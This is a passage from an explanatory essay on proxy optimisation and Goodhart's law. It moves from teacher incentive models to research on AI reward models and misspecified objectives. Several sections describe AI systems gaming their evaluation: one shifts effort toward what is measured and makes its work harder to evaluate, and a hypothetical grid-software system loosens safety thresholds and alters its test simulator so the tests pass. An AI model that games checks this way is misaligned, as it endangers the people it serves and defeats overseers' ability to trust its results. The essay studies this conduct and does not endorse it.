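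If n randomly chosen cases contain no large error, the rate of large errors is probably below 3/n, by the usual 95% standard. After 1,000 such cases, large errors could still affect one candidate in 333. That is good enough for a university that admits the top half of applicants, but not for one that admits one in 1,000, because candidates with large errors could outnumber the places.

More data help, but usually only the scores are plentiful, and the error is the difference between the score and a property that nobody has measured. Kwa and colleagues faced this problem when they examined *reward models*, AI models that score the answers of other AI models. Two reward models each scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in two of these three tests and ambiguous in the third.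 Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as a strong indication, but not proof, of light-tailed errors, and they couldn't rule out rarer strings with extreme scores. They also think the errors of these models probably depend on the quality of the text, in which case light tails would not be enough to make strict selection safe.

Checking the selected candidates often takes less work than looking for rare errors among everyone. In the example with a million candidates, the 100 winners could take a second exam whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. They would average about 0, which would expose the problem with a tenth of the work of the original check.

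## Why does effort leave what is not measured?

Selecting people by an indicator can go wrong even if none of them changes their behavior in response. If their pay or jobs depend on the indicator, they also have a reason to shift time from work it doesn't measure to work it does.

Economists usually analyse this response with a model from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their first example was a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed wage would be better, because they expected test-based pay to make teachers drill the basic skills that standardised tests cover and give up teaching curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing. Most earlier models of incentive pay couldn't represent the opponents' argument, because the worker in them chose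 only how much to do of a single task.

### Ten hours and two tasks

Suppose a teacher divides 10 hours a week between basic skills, which a test measures, and creative thinking, which it doesn't. The output in each is the square root of the hours spent on it. Each extra hour adds less than the one before, so four hours produce 2 units but nine produce only 3. The indicator M is the output in basic skills. The school values both outputs equally, so the property G is their sum.

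The teacher's choice depends on how much weight she gives each task, whether because of pay, pride in her work or anything else. Give basic skills a weight of 1 and creative thinking a weight of v. An extra hour on a task that already has h hours adds about 1/(2√h) to its output. She does best by her own weights when the last hour on each task is worth the same to her:

1/√(hours on basic skills) = v/√(hours on creative thinking)

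Creative thinking therefore gets v² hours for every hour of basic skills.

| Weight on creative thinking (v) | Hours on basic skills | Hours on creative thinking | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.10 | 3.72 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The hours shift faster than the weights, because v is squared. With a fifth of the weight, creative thinking gets a twenty-fifth as many hours as basic skills. When v falls from 1 to 0.5, creative thinking loses three of its five hours, but G falls by only 5%. By the bottom row, G has fallen by 29% while M has risen by 41%, so an education ministry that saw only the test results would think its reward had worked.

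Supporters of the reward could argue that it will also make the teacher work longer, which could make up for the poor division of her time, but only with a lot of extra work. With v at 0.2 she would need 14.4 hours to bring G back to 4.47, and with v at 0, 20 hours. A teacher on a fixed wage who works only 5 hours and divides them evenly produces a G of 3.16, as much as one who spends 10 hours on basic skills alone.

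### When a fixed wage is best

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of measured performance. Suppose there is one measured task and one unmeasured task, and the worker would do some of the unmeasured task even without a bonus. If the measure is free of random error, the best bonus per point is

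bonus rate = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the employer of another unit of effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of another unit on the unmeasured task. For each unit of effort the worker adds to the measured task, he takes d units from the unmeasured one. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and d is 0.5, the best bonus rate is 0.5. If work on one task makes the other easier, d is negative. If d is −0.5, the best rate rises to 1.5, because the bonus also encourages unmeasured work.

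If effort on the unmeasured task is worth 3 and d is 0.5, the formula gives a rate of −0.5, so the employer would want to penalise measured performance. But a worker can often lower his score without extra effort, for example by doing the measured task badly, and a penalty would give him a reason to do so. The employer then does best to offer no bonus, even though the measure is perfectly accurate and the measured task is useful. Random error in the measure brings the rate closer to zero, because it makes pay uncertain and most workers want compensation for that.

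Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that under stronger assumptions any bonus does harm. A contractor is renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. The proof relies on three assumptions:

1. An hour of effort costs the contractor the same whichever task he spends it on.
2. He is willing to work up to a certain number of hours without a bonus.
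3. The job is worthless to the homeowner if he gives no attention to the unmeasured task.

On a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how he divides his hours, so he can do as the homeowner asks. With a bonus for speed, however small, he earns more by spending every hour on speed, and the job becomes worthless. If the homeowner penalises speed instead, the contractor neglects speed entirely and works no longer than before. A fixed wage is therefore better than any bonus or penalty proportional to measured performance.

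The result is this extreme because the contractor is indifferent between the tasks, so the smallest bonus decides which one gets the effort. The teacher in the example above isn't indifferent, and a small change in her weights does little harm. So the proof shows that a fixed wage can be best, but not that it usually is.

With a fixed wage, an employer also loses whatever extra work a bonus would have produced. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes the economist Edward Lazear's study of a company that fits car windscreens, where output rose after the firm switched from salaries to payment per piece. Fitters worked harder, and the new pay attracted and kept workers who did well under it. Gibbons adds that not all jobs are as narrow and as easy to monitor.

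Some pay arrangements fit the theory. According to Holmstrom and Milgrom, contracts for home renovation rarely reward punctual completion, although delays are common, while commercial building contracts often do. They think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. They also mention a rival explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would make a deadline hard to enforce. In fast food, managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no pay tied to sales or profit, while franchise holders kept at least 90% of sales. Franchise holders also gain or lose with the restaurant's long-term value, so they have a reason to look after things that monthly sales don't reflect.

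Some evidence also comes from workers' behaviour. *Incentives for Lawyers* (2017) cites a study by Drago and Garvey, which found that Australian workers, mostly in manufacturing, helped each other less where promotion depended on individual performance.

An employer can sometimes avoid the conflict by splitting the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can help to put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong rewards, and the rest into another. This works only if different people can do the tasks separately. A school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative thinking, but a homeowner who wants a wall built quickly and carefully needs both from the same builder.

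### Distortion as an angle

An indicator can misdirect effort even when tasks don't compete for time. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by its risk and its *distortion*, the gap between the effort the indicator rewards and the effort that would serve the property best.

Gibbons gives a simple version of the model. Let each unit of effort on tasks 1 and 2 raise the property by f₁ and f₂, and the indicator by g₁ and g₂. The employer pays b for each point of the indicator. Effort levels a₁ and a₂ cost the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂², so effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring. He then chooses a₁ = b × g₁ and a₂ = b × g₂. A higher bonus makes him work more on both tasks, but the proportions always follow the indicator. The best bonus is

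b = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between f, the list of effects on the property, and g, the list of effects on the indicator. With this bonus, the value of the work minus the cost of the effort reaches a fraction cos²θ of the highest possible amount.

| Effects on the property (f) | Effects on the indicator (g) | cos θ | Best bonus | Share of the highest possible net value |
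|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 1 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 50% |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0% |

When the indicator omits a useful task, as with effects of (1, 1) on the property and (1, 0) on the indicator, the employer should still pay the full bonus. The worker ignores the second task, but he would also ignore it without a bonus, because in this version he does only what he is paid for. When the indicator counts a useless task, the best bonus is half the full bonus, because every increase in it also pays for wasted effort. For the school exam with weights of 2, 1 and 0, where the cosine was 0.77, even the best bonus achieves only 60% of the possible net value.

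A high correlation between the indicator and the property doesn't guarantee a small angle. A division's earnings and its company's share price may rise and fall together because both follow the economy. But the share price also reflects investments that will pay off years later, and a manager whose bonus depends on this year's earnings has no reason to make them. The correlation comes largely from booms and recessions, which he can't control, whereas the angle depends only on how his own actions affect earnings and the share price.

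Baker published a related model in 1992, in which a worker knows when extra effort will raise the indicator and when it will raise the property it is meant to measure. A salesman paid by the number of contracts he signs will work hardest in weeks when customers are ready to sign anything, even if the contracts of a slower week would be worth more to the firm. He puts his effort into the wrong occasions rather than the wrong tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the two problems are mathematically the same if effort on each occasion counts as a separate task.

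### The distortion index

Wang and Huang apply the theory of multiple tasks to AI systems in a preprint, a paper published before peer review. They assume that quality has at least two dimensions, that evaluation covers fewer dimensions than quality has, that training makes a system respond to its evaluation, and that the system has limited resources.

Let w be the weight that the designer gives a dimension of quality, and r the weight that the evaluation gives it. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour depends on the evaluation and not on what the designer wants. The system then acts as if it gave each dimension this weight:

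measured dimension: λr + (1 − λ)w

unmeasured dimension: (1 − λ)w

Their first proposition is that every unmeasured dimension gets less effort than it should, and that overall quality is lower than it could have been with the same resources. They prove this by comparing weights, since an unmeasured dimension keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight and every measured one keeps a larger fraction. Each dimension has diminishing returns and total effort is limited, so effort moves from unmeasured dimensions to measured ones. The result requires that the best plan would put some effort into every dimension. If an unmeasured dimension deserved no effort to begin with, there may be no loss.

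The proposition holds for any training method that meets the assumptions. It doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be negligible when λ is close to zero.

Wang and Huang define the *distortion index* D of a dimension as the system's weight on it divided by the designer's. For a measured dimension, D = λr/w + (1 − λ), and for an unmeasured one, D = 1 − λ. If λ is 0.8 and all the other weights are 1, D is 1 for the measured task and 0.2 for the unmeasured one. These values match the teacher's weights in the third row of the first table, so a system with the same 10 hours and square-root outputs would also spend 9.6 hours on the measured task and 0.4 on the unmeasured one.

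Only the ratio between the indices affects how effort is divided, so they are also wrong to claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. If the evaluation's weight r falls from 1 to 0.9, the measured task has an index of 0.92. Their rule implies that it should get fewer than 5 hours, but it gets about 9.5, because 0.92 is still 4.6 times the other task's index of 0.2. The index is useful for comparing dimensions that matter equally, but one dimension's index means little without the others.

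Developers could compute r for many reward models before releasing a system. The designer's weights would have to come from experts or user surveys, and someone would have to think of the unmeasured dimensions and list them. Wang and Huang suggest experiments to test their predictions but report none.

Their second proposition concerns AI agents that use tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that a fixed share of the pairs of tools each add one more, because an agent can combine two tools badly. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 20 tools give 210. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers falls towards zero as tools are added.

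The assumptions support that much, but not Wang and Huang's further conclusion that the distortion keeps growing without limit. Their first proposition shows that there is a loss, but not that it grows with the share of dimensions left out. Leaving out a hundred dimensions that hardly matter may do less damage than leaving out one that matters a great deal.

### Shifting effort and falsifying the record

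A teacher who stops teaching creative thinking to spend more time on basic skills has done nothing dishonest. Her pupils know more basic skills, and their scores accurately reflect this. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention her as an example of the distortions testing can cause, but her case differs from the first teacher's because her pupils' scores no longer measured what they knew.

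An inspector can check for cheating by looking for leaked answers or testing the pupils again with new questions. Neither check would find anything wrong with the honest teacher's results. To discover that she had stopped teaching creative thinking, someone would have to assess the pupils' creative thinking directly.

Many real cases are somewhere in between. Gibbons reports that division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady earnings growth by changing the dates of shipments and paying in advance for services. The shipments were real, but their timing made earnings a worse guide to how the business was doing. Car mechanics at Sears, who earned a commission based on the profits from repairs, persuaded customers to authorise repairs they didn't need. Those profits were real too, and the mechanics deceived the customers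 rather than the company's accountants. Sears abolished the commission in 1992.

A teacher who cares only about the recorded score and has no scruples will start altering answers once an hour of it adds more to the score than an hour of teaching. Suppose that, in the teacher example, each hour of altering answers adds 0.2 points. An hour of teaching adds more than that at first, but less after 6.25 hours. With 10 hours available, she therefore teaches for 6.25 and alters answers for 3.75. Her recorded score is 3.25, slightly above the 3.16 she could have earned honestly, but her pupils' real output in basic skills is only 2.5. She would spend any additional hours altering answers.

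Wang and Huang make a similar argument about AI systems. They place a system in the "Goodhart regime" as long as it only moves effort towards what the evaluation covers, and in the "Campbell regime", named after Donald Campbell, once it spends resources on making its work harder to evaluate. They conjecture that systems start doing this above some level of capability, because ordinary work has diminishing returns, and that above this level a more capable system may give its designer worse results. They give only partial arguments for both conjectures. The teacher example has a threshold like the one in the first conjecture, at 6.25 hours, but her extra hours beyond it are useless and do no further harm.

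### Does the number change what people want?

In all these models, the worker's wishes stay the same. The teacher may know that creative thinking matters and still neglect it because of the reward. If the school removed the reward, she would presumably go back to teaching it. She would not go back if the indicator had changed what she believes or wants.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, studied managers who treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for, which they call *surrogation*. For example, a company that wants loyal customers might track loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who surrogates comes to act as though a good survey score were loyalty. Choi and colleagues relate this to people's common habit of answering an easier question in place of a hard one without noticing the switch. In this example, the manager answers "What was the survey score?"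 instead of "Are our customers loyal?"

Two experiments supported the prediction that surrogation is most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of a goal, and less common when it depends on several measures of that goal. Seeing measures sometimes conflict may remind a manager that none of them is the goal. But surrogation is a confusion about what a measure represents, so these results don't show that pay changes what people value in the long run.

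The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Score* (January 2026) that numbers can do that too. He calls the process *value capture*. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle and still developing. An institution then offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the person begins to use that version to decide what to do.

Nguyen's main example is his own career. According to *The Score*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode about the book, he entered a profession that ranks departments and journals by prestige. Nobody told him to care about the rankings, but everyone talked in those terms, and he came to assume that success in philosophy meant climbing them. He grew so bored with his own writing that after ten years he almost left the profession. He then ignored the rankings and wrote about what he was curious about.

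Scores don't always have this effect. Rock climbers grade their routes by difficulty, and Publishers Weekly's review of *The Score* reports Nguyen's view that scoring helps players to be creative in games but distorts people's values in institutions. One plausible reason is that players can stop caring about the points when the game ends, while a philosopher who wants a job has to keep caring about journal rankings.

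Nguyen's story is persuasive, and many people will recognise the experience, but it is one person's account and has another possible explanation. A young philosopher who needs a permanent post has good reason to publish in prestigious journals whatever his values, and he might find the work dull because he is doing it for his career. If he was only responding to incentives, he should return to his old interests once he has a secure post, whereas if the rankings had changed his values, he might keep pursuing prestigious publications. Nguyen did eventually return to his old interests, though he saw this as a risk to his career.

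If value capture is common, a fixed wage is a weaker remedy than it is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Abolishing the bonus doesn't restore the teacher's interest in creative thinking if she has come to equate good teaching with good test results. The loss may also be harder to notice, because the people best placed to object no longer think anything is missing.

### Motivation that protects unmeasured work

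Many people do unmeasured work because they care about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers would teach some higher thinking skills without being paid extra for it, and their argument for a fixed wage depends on this. If people did nothing without a bonus, a fixed wage would produce no work, measured or unmeasured.

*The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), a working paper in economic theory, argues that an employer may do best to hire someone who cares more about the unmeasured work than the employer does. In its model, a manager divides a company's resources between profits, which are well measured, and social or environmental benefits, which are badly measured. He knows more than the board about how productive each use would be. A strong bonus for profits makes him act on what he knows about profits, but it also leads him to neglect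 the social benefits. A bonus for measured social benefits would only encourage him to improve the measured figures. But if he personally cares a great deal about those benefits, the board can pay him a strong bonus for profits without making him neglect them.

The teacher example shows how a reward and a personal preference can balance each other. Suppose a reward doubles the weight a teacher gives to basic skills.

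| What the teacher cares about | Hours on basic skills and creative thinking, without the reward | G | Hours with the reward | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 5 and 5 | 4.47 | 8 and 2 | 4.24 |
| Creative thinking twice as much | 2 and 8 | 4.24 | 5 and 5 | 4.47 |

The same reward does harm with the first teacher but helps with the second, who would otherwise neglect basic skills. Chaigneau and colleagues similarly conclude that a manager with a large financial bonus may still be committed to a social mission, since the company may need the bonus to stop him from pursuing the mission too far.

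Economists disagree about whether committed people should have stronger or weaker bonuses. In a 2016 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people who care more about the unmeasured task choose weaker bonuses for the measured one, because a strong bonus would draw them away from work they value. Chaigneau and colleagues reach the opposite result because the manager in their model decides only how to divide the resources, and his preference corrects the error the bonus would cause. Both results are theoretical. Even in the model by Chaigneau and colleagues, too strong a preference destroys value, and measuring the social benefits better reduces the advantage of hiring someone biased towards them.

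An employer who relies on such motivation also has to maintain it. If Nguyen is right, a teacher hired because she loves creative thinking might lose some of that interest after years of seeing her test results ranked against her colleagues'. The reward for test results, which once balanced her preference for creative thinking, would then draw her away from that unmeasured work.

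## How much harm can unlimited pursuit of an indicator do?

A teacher who spends all 10 of her hours on basic skills achieves 29% less than she could have. The loss can't be larger, because she has only 10 hours and her output in creative thinking can't fall below zero. Some things people value can fall far below zero, and an AI system can pursue an indicator far longer than a teacher would.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models when pursuing an incomplete objective does unlimited harm. In the model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that people value, and the property G rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The designer of an AI system can't list everything people value, so she gives it an indicator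 M that rises with some attributes and doesn't depend on the rest. The system then changes the world step by step until M is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that M ignores is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly without affecting M and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that M counts. M would then rise, so the state would not be final.

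### A website with four goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content on a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. G is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100, because users have limited attention and the page has limited space. (The teacher's 10 hours set the same kind of limit, since each task takes hours equal to the square of its output.) Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in M. A website that shows posts in date order might start with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue.

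| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | M | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, pursuing M brings the website to its best possible state, with 5 of everything. After that, each further gain in M does more harm than good. The last gain of 0.14 in M lowers G by 1.86. With floors at zero, the website ends up 29% below its best and somewhat worse than it started.

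Lower floors would not change this result. A well-being of −3 uses as much of the limit as a well-being of 3, because both square to 9, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite the example as a case of their theorem on unlimited harm, but the theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources, and here lowering well-being frees resources only until it reaches zero.

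Under a different limit, the outcome depends on the floor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical study of when pursuing such an indicator does harm, Neth (2026) considers a world with two attributes, happiness (x) and beauty (y). G is x + y, M is x alone, and the limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has 3.32 of each attribute, which gives a G of 6.64.

| Floor for beauty | Final happiness (M) | Final G |
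|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Each unit of beauty given up frees half as many resources as the one before. Lowering beauty from −9 to −10 raises happiness by only 0.00007, but a system that counts only happiness will still make that trade. M can never exceed 4.33, while G falls as far as the floor allows.

### When the loss has no limit

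Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for this kind of collapse. For any level of G, however low, the set of states that are at least that good and that the resources allow, ignoring the floors, must be *compact*. Here this means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, so anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction eventually either runs out of resources or makes the world worse than the chosen level.

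If this holds for every level, then pursuing any incomplete indicator eventually takes G below any level you name, provided that an ignored attribute has a low enough minimum. The proof starts with the states that the available resources allow and in which G is at least the chosen level. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest M. Lowering an ignored attribute from that state frees resources that can raise M further, which leads to a state outside the set. A system that gets close enough to the highest possible M therefore ends up with G below the chosen level.

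The condition fails if it is always worth giving up one attribute to get more of another. Neth gives the example of a limit of x + y ≤ 5 with G = x + 2y and M = y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to G. The system ends with G = 10 if the floor for x is 0 and with G = 20 if the floor is −10, so a lower floor makes the result better here.

According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, the condition tends to hold when putting resources into each attribute has diminishing returns, as the teacher's hours did. Diminishing returns are plausible for many things people value. But the harm is finite in any one world with fixed floors, and unlimited only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors.

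### Changing the objective along the way

The designer can do better by changing the indicator as the world changes. How well this works depends on what she can assume about the system. If she assumes nothing, her safest choice is to switch the system off at once, because it might destroy much diversity for a tiny gain in revenue.

Suppose instead that the system lowers an ignored attribute only to free resources for one that M counts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the gain in G from devoting a little more of the limited resources to it. On the website, an attribute at 1 is seven times as sensitive as one at 7. They prove that if M counts the most sensitive attributes, any small enough change that raises M also raises G. At the start, the designer would therefore still choose revenue and engagement for M, but she would watch the sensitivities and stop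 the system when all four attributes reached 5.

If the system can also hold the ignored attributes constant, she can reach the best state by always choosing an indicator that counts the most and the least sensitive attributes. On the website, she might first have the system raise the sum of revenue and diversity, which moves them from 1 and 7 to 5 each and raises G from 16 to 18. She then does the same with engagement and well-being, and G reaches its best value of 20, compared with 14.1 under a fixed indicator.

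This works only if the system changes the world slowly enough for her to react and lets her change its objective. Neth objects that she would also have to measure every attribute and its effect on G, and if she could do that, she would hardly need an indicator. The system would have to hold constant things that perhaps nobody can measure. Neth more modestly proposes stopping when things seem to be getting worse and looking for a better indicator. She would then need to know only whether G is rising or falling, but even this is hard to tell when harm appears late or has other causes.

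### Harm without a bottomless pit

Neth also doubts that the compactness condition explains ordinary failures. In the world of happiness and beauty with a floor of zero, pursuing happiness ends at a G of 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but better than starting with 2 of each. The condition holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only the first ends in harm.

The condition also rules out any G that has a lowest possible value. Neth replaces x + y with a function that ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. Pursuing happiness leads to the same lopsided state as before, although the condition now fails. Since such a G can't fall without limit, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell are right to exclude it from a theorem about unlimited loss. But most failures that matter aren't unlimited, so a general account of them needs some other condition.

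Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some ignored attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If it holds, the first theorem implies that pursuing the indicator without limit makes things worse than they are now. For example, a university department that maximizes its publication count would end up worse off if no number of papers could make up for their having no significance.

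Actual Balance is stricter than the argument needs. A website with no well-being but 5.77 of each of the other three attributes has a G of 17.3, which is better than the starting value of 16, so the condition fails. Yet pursuing revenue and engagement still lowers G to 14.1. The argument needs only that today's state be better than every state in which *all* the ignored attributes are at their floors. This weaker condition comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it replaces a question about geometry with one that people can try to answer, which is whether a world with none of the things we don't measure would be worse than this one.

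Even when pursuing the indicator makes things worse, it may be better than finding and pursuing G itself, which takes more effort. Neth suggests comparing the loss from pursuing the indicator with that effort. In the website example, pursuing the indicator ends 5.9 points below the best state, so measuring all four attributes is worthwhile if the effort is worth less than 5.9 points.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

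Neth also points out that the model is limited to indicators that ignore some attributes entirely. An indicator might instead count everything but give it the wrong weights, as a composite score can. Or it might count a stand-in, something people don't value in itself but that usually goes with something they do. Neth shows that the first theorem extends to stand-ins, because pursuing one still drives whatever it ignores to its floor.

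Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, extended the model to indicators that rise with every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They call these *tradeoff proxies* ("proxy" is the usual word for an indicator in AI research). The *Pareto frontier* is the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. If the attributes can't grow or fall without limit, then for every state on the frontier, some tradeoff proxy leads to it. The worst a tradeoff proxy can do is therefore to lead to the worst state on the frontier.

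On the website, with floors at zero, that state has a revenue of 10 and nothing else, so G is 10. Simple weights come close to it if M counts revenue ten times as heavily as each of the other attributes. The system then ends with 9.85 of revenue and 0.99 of each of the rest. This gives a G of 12.8, lower than the 14.1 that came from ignoring diversity and well-being. Including every attribute therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, though it does ensure that no attribute falls unless another rises.

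### One wrong score

Cross and colleagues also asked how closely an AI system's scores must match people's values before the system can safely optimise. They call a set of scores *catastrophic* if G always falls towards its lowest possible value as the system becomes more powerful, whatever the starting point and the method of optimisation.

In one example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. People want both trains to go straight. If one train turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

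| Setting of the switches | Value to people (G) | Score used by the system (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Three of the four scores are exactly right, but the system will choose the crash.

Suppose a world has a finite number of states, N, values run from 0 to 1, and no state is perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that a test rules out every catastrophic set of scores only if it allows errors in less than 1/N of the states, which means no errors. The proof generalizes the railway example by changing the worst state's score to 1 and leaving the other scores unchanged. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so even a system that scores 99.9999% of them correctly could be catastrophic.

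Perfect states make the requirement less strict. If k states get the full score of 1 from people, and people's values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic set of scores needs at least k + 1 errors. It has to overrate the worst state and underrate every perfect one, because otherwise the system might choose a perfect state. With 9 perfect states out of 100, a test that allows up to 9 errors is therefore strict enough.

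In a world that varies continuously, no such test is strict enough, because scores that are nearly right almost everywhere can still have a narrow spike at the worst state. Cross and colleagues admit that the spike in their proof isn't natural, and they expect the most natural scores that pass a strict test to match people's values well.

### How much an objective has to say

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe. They consider objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that led to them. A designer can use such an objective to reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but the objective doesn't restrict how the cure is found.

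One example is a system that maintains the software of an electricity grid and has to keep outages low and pass safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The system therefore loosens the thresholds, which raises the risk of a disastrous blackout, and alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A system that acted at random would be safe, because the operators would almost never accept its changes. The designer can forbid each trick she knows about, but there are too many to list in advance.

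Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information, in bits:

information needed ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the best chance that a capable system has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over the situations it might face. If p is low, the objective has to identify many good outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible. D depends on the lowest acceptable average value, t, and on a number r slightly above what the system would achieve by pursuing an objective that has nothing to do with people's preferences:

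D = t log₂(t/r) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − r))

If t is 0.5 and r is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, about the length of a novel. That's a lot to write by hand, but very little compared with the data used to train AI systems.

Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger number. They suggest that describing one outcome of the grid software might take terabytes, and that the objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe one. For D to reach terabytes, the odds against finding a safe outcome by chance would need to have trillions of digits. Safe outcomes may be that rare if nearly every conceivable arrangement of the world is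 useless disorder, as Marklund and colleagues seem to assume, but the theorem doesn't establish that they are.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so a system that learns that one blackout is bad can infer nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value, and they argue that the number of groups needed would still be huge. But even then the system can infer nothing about one group from another, whereas people, and AI systems trained on what people write, generalise much more widely.

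### Why a crude objective can still be useful

Even a very crude objective can help when capability is limited. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits an objective is allowed to contain, some objective within that limit, pursued with some level of optimisation pressure, does better on average than acting without information. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. It requires only that some of the best uninformed plans turn out better than others.

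In an invented example, half of all possible plans are poor, with a G of 0.4, and almost all the others are decent, with a G of 0.6. The indicator gives poor plans a score of 0 and decent ones a score of 1. One plan in a million is a disaster with a G of 0, but the indicator mistakenly gives it a score of 2. With optimisation pressure λ, the system multiplies the odds of each plan by e^(λ × score). This rule results when a system seeks a high score but is penalised for moving away from its original behaviour, as in the proof by Marklund and colleagues.

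| Optimisation pressure (λ) | Chance of the disaster | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.60 |
| 10 | 4% | 0.57 |
| 15 | 87% | 0.08 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

People who pursue an indicator moderately mostly improve what it measures correctly and rarely exploit its error, but under strong pressure they exploit almost only the error. Similarly, when exam scores contained rare large errors, raising the cut-off increased the share of selected candidates whose scores had those errors.

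Developers already limit the pressure, for example by stopping training early or by penalising a system for moving far from its original behaviour. Cross and colleagues favour *quantilisers*, which choose at random among the better options instead of taking the best. But the theorem doesn't give the right amount of pressure. In the example, finding the best level requires knowing about the one disastrous plan in a million. Limiting the pressure also gives up whatever a stronger system could have achieved with a better objective.

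### Existence and frequency

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem applies to every incomplete indicator in worlds that meet its conditions. The theorems by Cross and colleagues are weaker, since they show only that at least one catastrophic set of scores can pass a given test. Cross and colleagues point out that estimating how often this happens would require knowing how likely training is to produce each possible set of scores. Learned functions tend to be simple, which may make isolated spikes in the scores unlikely, but nobody has yet estimated the probability.

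Suppose a fault at the railway junction gives one of the four settings, picked at random, a random score between 0 and 1. The system chooses the setting that causes the crash only if the fault affects that setting and its new score is above 0.9. The chance of this is 1 in 40, even though a catastrophic set of scores certainly exists.

More errors make failure much more likely but usually milder. With 20 switches and random scores for one setting in 10,000, about 105 of the million settings have wrong scores. If the best correct score is 0.9, about ten of the wrong scores will probably be higher, and the chance that none will be is roughly 1 in 36,000. The system will therefore almost certainly choose a wrongly scored setting, but that setting is effectively random and unlikely to be the very worst. The result is much like selection with heavy-tailed errors, where the strictest selection did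 no better than chance.

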